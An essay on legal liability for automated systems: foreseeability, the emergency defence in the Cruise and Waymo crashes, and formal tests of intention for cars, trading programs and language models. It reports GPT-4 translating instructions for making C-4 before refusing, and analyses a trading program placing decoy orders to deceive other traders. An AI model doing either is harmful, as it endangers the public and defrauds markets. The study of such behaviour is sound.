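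A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected it, whereas recklessness depends on what the defendant actually knew. In a negligence claim, the harm must come from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a man who carelessly hands a child a loaded pistol is not liable if the child drops it and breaks a toe, because the act was careless due to the risk that somebody would be shot.

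The exact sequence of events does not have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. Florida's Supreme Court similarly held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a defendant need not be able to foresee the precise way an injury happens.

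Whether a harm is foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would repeatedly relabel a woman with a bicycle and lose track of her each time. If a court required that much detail, hardly any software failure would be foreseeable. Almost any injury is foreseeable, though, if the description is only that a machine might hurt someone. The sensible description of the Tempe crash is that a test car hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had trained its operators to prevent exactly that, so it could hardly claim that the crash was unforeseeable. Likewise, the dropped phone in *Benavides* was a detail, and the foreseeable harm was that a distracted driver would rely on Autopilot and hit someone.

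### When nobody could have predicted what the software would do

Foreseeability is harder to establish when software learns, because its developers may be unable to say what it will do in a new situation. A defendant could argue that nobody was negligent because nobody could have predicted what the software did. Gaakeer discusses the resulting "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can reasonably be held responsible for a serious accident because the process that led to it was unpredictable or opaque.

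The usual reply is that developers know their software is unpredictable, so they should foresee that it will sometimes do something dangerous. The NTSB applied this reasoning to the Tempe crash. It accepted that an experimental system would make mistakes, including in recognising objects, but said that Uber should have anticipated them and added further safeguards.

The defendant can object that this amounts to strict liability, as Judge Cason said of a similar argument in a defamation case about ChatGPT. But a negligence claimant must show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. Many precautions work even if nobody predicted the particular error. A second operator can brake whatever caused the software's mistake, and a slower car gives everyone more time to react. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators,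 monitored their attention and drove no faster than 25 mph.

The reply largely succeeds for cars, because they can injure people in only a few ways and developers can guard against most of these without understanding every error. It is weaker for a general-purpose AI agent with access to email, payments and other computers, because "it might do something harmful" does not describe a kind of harm or suggest a specific precaution. A claimant would have to identify a narrower risk, such as the agent sending money to the wrong person, and show that the developer should have guarded against it.

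General unpredictability is not enough to prove recklessness either. Gaakeer warns that if foreseeing an abstract risk were enough, negligence would be hard to distinguish from the lowest form of intention in German and Dutch law, and liability would move towards strict liability. The same problem would arise in American law if a developer's awareness that all software can fail counted as conscious disregard of a substantial risk. Prosecutors or plaintiffs need evidence that the developer knew of a more specific danger and had no good reason to accept it.

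Developers often gain that knowledge after the first accident. Gaakeer describes a Dutch crash in 2017 in which a Tesla built in 2014 failed to react to another vehicle that was changing lanes. The manufacturer acknowledged that the model detected vehicles directly ahead well but not those that moved suddenly. Vehicles change lanes all the time, so a manufacturer that knows of this weakness can foresee similar crashes. Whether the manufacturer was reckless would depend on how often the system failed, what the company did to warn drivers or correct the fault, and whether it knew that drivers were relying on the system anyway.

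## The sudden emergency defence in the Cruise and Waymo collisions

The sudden emergency doctrine in American negligence law recognises that a driver may know pedestrians sometimes step into the road and still have no time to react when one does. Courts developed it for people who had to act in a moment of fright. Two collisions in California raise the question of whether a company can rely on it when a computer was driving. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between two cars.

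### What the defence requires

The defence applies only if the driver faced a sudden and unexpected danger that they did not create and that left no time to deliberate, and then acted as a reasonable person would in that position. Under California's standard jury instruction, the driver must prove this. Their choice can be reasonable even if another would have turned out safer.

"Defence" is a slightly loose word for the doctrine, because a driver in an emergency still has to be reasonably careful. Section 296 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* treats an emergency as one factor in deciding whether the driver's choice was reasonable, and adds that the driver remains liable for any earlier carelessness that produced the emergency. Section 9 of the *Restatement (Third)* likewise treats an emergency as a circumstance to take into account.

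The best-known case is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941). An armed robber jumped into a New York taxi, and the driver leapt out while it was still moving. The empty taxi ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children, but the judge held that the driver had not been negligent. *Chevis v. Farm Bureau* (1974), described in Okun and Rawlings's *Mitigating Potential Liability Posed by Autonomous Vehicle Crash Optimization Systems* (2018), involved a more ordinary traffic hazard. A Louisiana driver came upon two vehicles stopped on the road at night, swerved off the road and struck the plaintiff, but was not liable either.

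Some states no longer let judges give jurors a separate instruction on emergencies. Mississippi dropped it in 1980, and Colorado did so in 2013 in *Bedor v. Johnson*, a case about a driver who lost control on ice. The Colorado Supreme Court thought the ordinary instruction on reasonable care already covered emergencies and that a second one could mislead jurors into applying a lower standard. Arizona kept the instruction but told judges in 1997 to save it for unusual cases. Drivers in all these states can still argue that they had no time.

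### The first impact in San Francisco

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to review the crash and published a redacted version of the review with its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). At about 9.29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan in the lane to its left set off from a traffic light. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

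The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, came off it 1.17 seconds before the second impact and landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before that impact. The Cruise software had tracked her accurately until the Nissan hit her, but then lost track of her intermittently. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an object it had not identified. The car had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

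Cruise announced that its car had "unavoidably struck" the woman. That fairly describes what a human driver could have done. Exponent estimated that an attentive driver takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to an expected hazard, and two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. But it also calculated that the car would have missed her if the software had called for braking the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. No computer reacts instantly, so some contact was probably unavoidable by then. By a rough calculation, though, with a delay of a fifth of a second the car would have hit her at about 11 mph instead of 18.6.

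The emergency arguably began earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Exponent accepted that some reasonable drivers would have braked on seeing that collision, while others might have missed it because of glare or one of the car's pillars. The Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly. Its software had checked whether the Nissan or the woman would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

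In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) examines an even earlier moment. While the woman was crossing its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and to slow down where necessary. If so, Cruise could not use the emergency to excuse that earlier carelessness. But the woman left the lane safely about five seconds before the car hit her, and the danger then came from the Nissan, so a jury could reasonably decide that the acceleration did not create the emergency.

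The defence therefore fits the first impact fairly well if the jury compares the car with a human driver, but less well if the jury expects a computer to keep track of a person it has just seen another car hit.

### The decision to pull over

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

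Cruise had designed the software to choose between stopping and pulling over after a collision. According to the company's recall notice, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator) published, the choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg. The software wrongly located her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but it treated this one as a side collision and tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software did not register this. The car stopped when the software detected a fault, caused by her body interfering with a wheel.

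This part of the crash doesn't meet the requirements of the defence. The woman was in great danger, but moving the car protected nobody. The car was stationary and didn't have to make another decision within a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car's response also fell short of the human standard, because Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without finding out what.

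Cruise had a reason for the pull-over rule, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision. Koopman suggests that the company may also have felt pressure to clear the road quickly, because its stranded taxis had repeatedly blocked streets. But when assessing a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a possible person. The design therefore allowed the car to drive away without human approval after hitting what might be a pedestrian. The engineers may not have imagined a woman trapped underneath, but they could have foreseen that the software would sometimes misjudge where the car had hit someone.

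The car's error is evidence of negligence in its design. It could also be evidence of recklessness if tests had shown such errors and managers had accepted them. It is not evidence of purpose, because dragging the woman served no goal of the company or the software. Cruise reportedly settled with her in 2024, so no jury considered the question. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company also admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

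### The child in Santa Monica

The Waymo collision happened at about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

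The taxi stopped almost immediately and stayed there until a remote worker in Michigan, after calling the emergency services, directed it to the kerb. Waymo therefore does not have to explain a manoeuvre like Cruise's pull-over.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

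A simplified example shows why the reaction time makes such a difference. Suppose a car is travelling at 7.6 metres per second (17 mph) when a child appears 5 metres ahead, and that it can brake at 7 m/s². If v is its speed, t the reaction time, d the distance and a the braking rate, the speed at impact is

√(v² − 2a(d − vt)).

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car covers 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. It has 3.5 metres left, and it hits the child at about 3 m/s. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds would need 11.4 metres just to react, so the car reaches the child at full speed. The same calculation at lower speeds gives these results:

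| Speed before braking | 0.2-second reaction | 0.5-second reaction | 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | Hits at 3.0 m/s | Hits at 6.4 m/s | Hits at 7.6 m/s |
| 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | Stops 0.45 m short | Hits at 4.7 m/s | Hits at 6.7 m/s |
| 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | Stops 2.7 m short | Stops 1.3 m short | Hits at 4.5 m/s |

A lack of room to stop can support a sudden emergency defence for an automated car, though a lack of time to think hardly can. At 17 mph, braking alone takes 4.1 metres in this example, so if the child had appeared 4 metres away, the car could not have stopped in time even if it had reacted instantly.

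The example also suggests that Waymo was not comparing its car with a driver who was slow to react. A reaction time of half a second gives an impact at 6.4 m/s (14 mph), which is Waymo's figure for the attentive human. Exponent cites research in which most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds. The real distances and braking rate may have differed, but a typical driver already travelling at 17 mph might well have hit the girl harder than Waymo's model predicts.

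The comparison begins when the girl appears, so it does not consider whether 17 mph was already too fast. A careful driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down. In the example, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped just in time. The crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo can fairly say that its car was well below the limit, but a speed limit is a maximum, and a reasonable driver goes slower when children may run into the road.

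The 14 mph figure is also hard to verify because it comes from Waymo's own model. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes the company's method for modelling an attentive driver's response, but outsiders need the details of this crash to test the result. The NTSB's preliminary account gives the taxi's speed before braking but not at impact.

NHTSA's investigation covers the period before the girl appeared as well as the braking. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Police said that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That may reduce any compensation she receives,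 but crossing in the wrong place does not by itself make a child outside a school an unexpected danger.

The NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026, with no finding on its probable cause. In November, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). If NHTSA finds a persistent fault in how the cars behave around schoolchildren, it will be harder for Waymo to call a later accident of that kind unexpected.

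On the published facts, Waymo has a good argument about its braking and an uncertain one about its speed.

### Choices made before the emergency

Neither collision involved a choice between victims, but lawyers and philosophers have written a great deal about such choices because a company could decide in advance whom its cars should protect. Okun and Rawlings recommend that manufacturers design the software to avoid the most serious injury, even if that means causing several minor ones, and to protect the people in the car when other factors are equal.

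Okun and Rawlings apply the rules to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a tree, too close for the car to stop. Under these rules, a car traveling at 25 mph should swerve into a tree, because its safety equipment will probably protect the occupant. At 45 mph, hitting the tree could kill the occupant, so the car should hit the pedestrian. They defend these results partly by citing the emergency doctrine, under which a human driver who made the same choice would probably not be negligent.

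But the doctrine makes allowances for drivers because they have no time to weigh the alternatives, and engineers have months to do so. The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that this extra time makes programmers more responsible for the decision, while we may forgive a driver's bad split-second reaction. A written rule to hit the pedestrian at 45 mph then looks like a decision made long before the crash to injure someone.

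The usual reply is that the engineers chose a general policy, not this victim. They didn't know who would step out or whether anyone would, and the policy may reduce everybody's risk of serious injury. The law supports this reply because the injury is a side effect of protecting the occupant. The victim's anonymity would not be enough, since a man who leaves a bomb in a crowded station because he wants people to die intends to kill, even though he has no idea who will be there.

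An injury could still count as intended if people at the company knew it was practically certain. With enough cars on the road, a manufacturer may be almost sure that the rule will eventually injure somebody. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* keeps that statistical knowledge from making every such injury an intentional tort. It would limit the substantial certainty test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a particular area. A moment before impact, the car's software might calculate a 99% chance of hitting the pedestrian, but nobody at the company would know in time.

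So the policy probably doesn't amount to an intention to injure, but it could still be unreasonable. Okun and Rawlings' second rule favours the people who pay for the car over people who have no say in its design, and a jury could find that a company had disregarded pedestrians' safety to please its customers. If the rule benefited everyone equally, the company would have a much better case.

Necessity can justify causing one harm to prevent a greater one, even when the defendant had time to deliberate. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the law forbids. A defendant who negligently created the situation cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only negligence, and the same rule applies to recklessness. English law recognises the defence more narrowly. In *In re F* (1990), a case about medical treatment without consent, Lord Goff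 explained that the principle was "one of necessity, not emergency", so a lack of time is not essential.

Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology, applied this body of law to programmed cars in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017). He started from the difference between a justification, which makes an act permissible, and an excuse, which reduces the blame for a wrongful one. Panic can excuse a driver, but an engineer programming a car at a desk is not panicking and therefore needs a justification.

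The doctrine of necessity gives engineers less freedom than a count of lives would suggest. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to survive, and the court convicted them of murder even though more people might have died otherwise. Santoni de Sio also considers the ban on intentional killing outside self-defence, the difficulty of measuring losses on one scale, and the rights and responsibilities of the people involved. For instance, a pedestrian on the pavement has not accepted the risks of riding in the car.

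The boy's death was the sailors' means of survival, but a swerving car doesn't need to hit anybody to save its occupant. That makes the programmed swerve easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether a company may shift danger from its customer to a bystander. Germany's Road Traffic Act has addressed part of the problem since 2021 by requiring driverless cars to put human life above other interests and forbidding them to rank people by personal characteristics when lives are at risk either way.

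A necessity defence would not succeed for Cruise's pull-over, because pulling over could normally do no more than clear a lane and reduce the risk of another collision. Those benefits do not outweigh the risk of driving over an injured person.

### A human or a machine standard

The result in both collisions depends on whom a court compares the car with. British and international rules mostly use a good human driver as the minimum standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping describes a similar driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.

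American courts have no established standard for a machine driver. They had an early chance to set one when Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors after colliding with a Cruise car in San Francisco in 2017. The car had begun to change lanes and then moved back. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, by Marchant and Bazzi, recounts that the case settled even though the police report had blamed only Nilsson.

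If a plaintiff sues over a defective design, courts generally ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, they usually consider whether a safer design was feasible. A jury applying that test to the first impact in San Francisco could ask what better tracking software would have achieved, even if no human could have stopped in time. Okun and Rawlings concede that negligence rules for drivers may not apply to product claims and that people may expect automated cars to do better than humans.

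Automated cars can avoid more collisions than people can, so Marchant and Bazzi worry that a plaintiff could argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers might then face more liability even as the number of accidents falls, and might hold back cars that would save lives.

That is a real drawback, but a purely human standard has one too, because it would let a manufacturer skip a cheap fix whenever a person would also have crashed. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed holding a "computer driver" to at least the care that the law expects of a human one. This would work well as a minimum, with the ordinary test for defective design applying above it. Cruise's pull-over would fall below the minimum. The result for the first impact would depend on whether a feasible design could have kept track of the woman, and the result in Waymo's case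 would depend on whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph beside that queue.

A court should apply the same standard to the whole sequence of events, whichever standard it picks. Koopman criticises Exponent's review for moving between several. Exponent accepts that the software was confident enough to accelerate towards a woman in a crosswalk, then treats her reappearance as too difficult for an immature system to follow, and then excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time. Cruise could not expect a jury to accept that its car had a computer's ability to predict but, a few seconds later, should be held only to a human's reaction time.

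## A formal test for intention, applied to a car and a trading program

Nobody suspected the Cruise or Waymo software of trying to hit anyone. If a car's behaviour did raise that suspicion, an investigator would have to determine whether the collision was intended or accidental, and the designers of a learned system might be unable to help. Several computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test a program for it. Most of their tests involve changing a single predicted result of an action and checking whether the program would still choose that action.

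Hal Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives a practical reason for such a test, even though no court can convict software. A person who uses a program as a tool for a crime is guilty of that crime. But if the program learned the conduct by itself, prosecutors can't treat its owner as an accomplice, because an accomplice has to assist somebody else's crime and a program can't commit one. An accepted definition of intent would at least make it harder for the owner to deny knowing what the program was trying to do.

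### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Ashton, a researcher at University College London, built the definitions from criminal law rather than psychology. A program directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is able to observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
4. It aims at the result.

The third condition doesn't require the result to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Ashton also treats every necessary step towards an intended result as intended.

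The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because "aim" is nearly a synonym for "intend". Ashton at first offered a shortcut that also counted the condition as met if the program had an alternative it estimated was less likely to cause the result. Jurors reason much like this about a man who points a gun he knows to be loaded at someone's head and fires. But the shortcut is far too broad. Under it, anyone who drives to work instead of staying at home aims at a crash, because driving is more likely to cause one. Ashton later replaced the shortcut with a counterfactual condition, under which a program aims at a result if it would have acted differently had the action been unable to produce that result.

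Oblique intent covers side effects. The program must directly intend something else and must estimate that the side effect is almost certain. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, expresses this as two probabilities, either of which is enough:

P(side effect, given the action) > C

P(side effect, given that the action achieves its purpose) > C

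Ashton does not set a figure for C, the threshold for "almost certain". The second probability covers cases like a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But if it explodes and he gets his money, they will certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge includes only the first probability, while a 1993 Law Commission draft used the second.

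Ashton's last category, ulterior intent, concerns plans. A program has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result, under the definitions above, and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. A program that stops learning before its release is committed in this sense from the first day.

### Guaranteeing the result

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already worked out a counterfactual test in detail. They assume that the agent gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The agent intends to affect a result if

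score of the chosen action ≤ best score of any alternative, with the result fixed as the chosen action would have left it.

In other words, if the result were guaranteed without the action, the agent would have no reason left to prefer the action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who waters her plants. She would stop if they were guaranteed to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow.

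Because an agent may act for several reasons at once, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of results that passes the test when fixed together. They also distinguish intending to affect something from intending a particular outcome, and they count only the best of the possible outcomes as intended. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies.

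Ward and colleagues found a fault in that last step. Suppose an algorithm shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which produces the most viewing time but is outside the algorithm's control. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends people to watch only when they have fallen asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by examining each set of circumstances separately, so that an agent can intend only what it believes its action causes in those circumstances. Both accounts cover only direct intent and never count a side effect as intended, however certain it is. Ashton's work on oblique intent was meant to fill this gap.

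### A decoy order

Suppose a trading program pays 1 to place a decoy order and gains 10 if other traders react to it. Its only alternative is to do nothing, which scores 0. Placing the order scores 9, so the program places it. If we block the reaction, placing the order scores −1, so the program does nothing. The reaction was therefore a means to the profit and counts as intended.

Guaranteeing the reaction gives the same answer. If the other traders were going to react anyway, the program would score 10 without the order and 9 with it, so it would not place the order. The answer also doesn't depend on the decoy usually working. With a 20% chance of a reaction, the order has an expected score of 1 (0.2 × 10 − 1), which is still better than doing nothing, and the program still would not place the order if the reaction were blocked.

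The test can miss an intention if it checks each result separately. Suppose two firms might each react, and each reaction is worth 10 to the program. If we block one firm's reaction, the program still makes 9 and still places the order, so testing each firm separately would suggest that it intended neither reaction. Ashton describes the same problem with a bomber who holds two insurance policies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid it by searching for a set of results. If we block both reactions together, the program no longer places the order.

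This establishes that the program meant to make others react, but the American spoofing statute requires an intent to cancel the order. This is a form of ulterior intent, and Ashton's definition is too broad to test for it, because an honest trader can also be committed to cancelling if bad news arrives. A better check is to compare the program's scores for completing the large order and for cancelling it. If the program scores a completed trade at −30 in every situation it foresees, the trade was never its goal. If it scores the trade above zero when it places the order, it was trying to trade and kept cancellation as a fallback. Coscia's program would clearly fail this check, because its cancellation conditions covered every case.

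The guarantee test is awkward to apply to the cancellation because it requires the program's score for cancelling an order it never placed. Ashton makes this criticism of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which needs scores even for impossible situations, such as an insurance payout for a plane that didn't explode.

### A swerve

Now take a car whose planner scores braking at 60 and swerving at 45. These are costs, so it swerves. The 45 comes entirely from a 0.9 chance of an injury that the cost function prices at 50. If we remove the injury, swerving costs nothing and the car still swerves. If we instead give the pedestrian the same 0.9 chance of injury whatever the car does, braking costs 105 and swerving still costs 45. The injury was a side effect, and the planner counted it as a reason against swerving. (Ashton's discarded shortcut would have called it an aim, because braking was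 less likely to hurt anyone.)

The car therefore did not directly intend the injury, but it may have obliquely intended it if a predicted probability of 0.9 is close enough to certainty. Neither "practically certain" in the *Model Penal Code* nor "virtual certainty" in *Woollin* is defined as a percentage. If C is 0.85, the car obliquely intended the injury, and if C is 0.95, it did not. Under *Woollin*, a result is virtually certain if only some unforeseen intervention could prevent it. The planner predicted a one in ten chance that the pedestrian would escape unhurt without any intervention, so the injury looks very likely rather than virtually certain.

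Taking a very high risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, and that depends on whether the 60 for braking represents something grave, such as the likely death of a passenger, or something minor, such as a dented bumper. The formula, unlike the single swerve, also shows that the car would have swerved even if injury were certain, because the penalty for swerving would then be 50, still less than the 60 for braking. If an engineer understood this and knew that the 60 represented a dent, a jury could reasonably find the engineer reckless.

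Ashton's second probability, the chance of injury given that the manoeuvre succeeds, could change the result. Say the car clears the obstacle in 90 swerves out of 100 and injures the pedestrian in the same 90, because it has to drive across the pavement to get past. In the other ten it hits the obstacle. (Adding 60 for each of those ten raises the average cost of swerving to 51, so the car still swerves.) The overall chance of injury is still 0.9, but it is 1 when the manoeuvre succeeds. Ashton would call that oblique intent, but under the *Model Penal Code* it would probably still be recklessness at most.

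### Options, estimates and descriptions

A verdict also depends on which other manoeuvres the test compares with the swerve. This is easiest to see in a method that doesn't use the car's scores at all. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the chance of a collision under the car's actual behaviour with the lowest and highest chances that any realistic driving could have produced:

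intention quotient = (actual chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

A quotient of 1 means that the car drove as it would have if it had been set on a collision, and 0 means that it did everything possible to avoid one. The bottom half of the fraction, which they call the scope of agency, measures how much influence the car had. If it is very small, they draw no conclusion. Here is the quotient for the swerve with three different lists of options, using the chance of injury:

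| Options and their chances of injury | Quotient for the swerve | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Brake (0), swerve (0.9) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Brake (0), swerve (0.9), steer straight at the pedestrian (1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Brakes have failed: gentle swerve (0.85), swerve (0.9) | 1 | 0.05 |

The first row would count as evidence of intention, although we know from the planner's scores that the injury counted against the action. The quotient shows only that the behaviour is consistent with an aim, and when there are only two options, the more dangerous one always gets a 1. Testing more scenes would help. If the car still swerved right when the pedestrian was standing on the left, it was evidently not aiming to hit the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate such variations when a result is inconclusive, as does *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that sets out the same method, but a quotient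 of 1 would end the inquiry before any variations were generated.

The result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves one. Under the test, he intended to save a life when his choice is compared with doing nothing, and also to protect his shoes when it is compared with saving two. Investigators of a car crash should likewise compare what the car did with what a careful driver would have done, to see what the car's action protected. However, if the planner never generated a harmless manoeuvre that was physically possible, the omission is not evidence of an aim, though it may be evidence that the engineers were negligent.

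The program's own estimates matter because intention is subjective. If the planner had estimated a 0.02 chance of injury when the real chance was 0.9, the car would not have obliquely intended the injury, and an investigator would want to know why the estimate was so wrong.

The hardest choice is how finely to describe the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision is needed to stop the trolley. If the model includes only the death, the person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is right for someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

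A lawyer defending the decoy program could use this to argue that the program needed other traders to buy, and that whether they were fooled made no difference to its score. But under Ashton's rule about necessary steps, if the traders would not have bought without a false impression of demand, that impression was as necessary as the purchase. However, a program whose model of the market contains only orders and prices has no estimate of what anyone believes, so it would fail Ashton's second and third conditions for intending to deceive.

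### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their test that needs no access to scores. An investigator guarantees a result and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward's team applied this version to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin at the end. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as before. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though the designers had trained it to get coins. A program trained with coins in varied places did go for them.

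They then tried OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple" instead.

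One result seemed wrong. The model agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Under a literal reading of the test, the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that result was guaranteed anyway. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the name changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

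The added sentence both guaranteed the result and named the explosive, so either could have caused the refusal. A control would be to name C-4 without claiming to know the recipe. If the model refused then too, the name would explain the refusal. Testing a trading agent built on a language model would require the same care, because telling it that other traders will not react to an order may also alert it that somebody suspects the order.

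Deciding what counts as a change in behaviour is also difficult. A car brakes or swerves, but a language model can express the same decision in thousands of ways. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out that the model's actions are often only implicit in its text, and propose comparing high-level features of the action instead of individual words. For a trading agent, the feature might be whether it places a large order.

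### Learned systems and thermostats

The most serious technical objection is that a learned system may have no scores to inspect and no explicit model of causes. Ashton concedes that treating an agent as maximising a known utility is a strong assumption. The behavioural test avoids that assumption, but Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with their score-based definition only for a system that chooses the best action under every possible change to its environment and never changes course without a strict gain. No real system is that reliable, so the proof does not apply to real systems, and they say it is unclear how close language models come to meeting its conditions.

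A court may not need perfect reliability. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that capable agents respond to changes in expected payoffs even in unfamiliar situations, and offers an interactive simulation in which language models do so. If a particular trading agent consistently stops placing large orders when they can't move the price, that is good evidence that it places those orders to move the price, whatever it would do in an unfamiliar market. Experiments on a neural network's internals may add to that evidence.

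A behavioural test broad enough to include language models may also include a thermostat. If a room is guaranteed to stay warm, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test it apparently "intended" to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it becomes more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. A thermostat does badly by that standard, because it keeps heating a room while the heat escapes through an open window, and it heats a room that is already warm if someone holds ice against the sensor.

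Ashton excludes thermostats more directly by requiring an agent to have plans, preferences and its own causal model for predicting results. This may also exclude some programs that matter, such as a trading program that learned by trial and error and may not predict anything explicitly. Ashton answers that such programs plan implicitly, because training feeds the value of later states back into earlier choices. That is plausible, but it again makes the boundary between agents and other systems a matter of degree.

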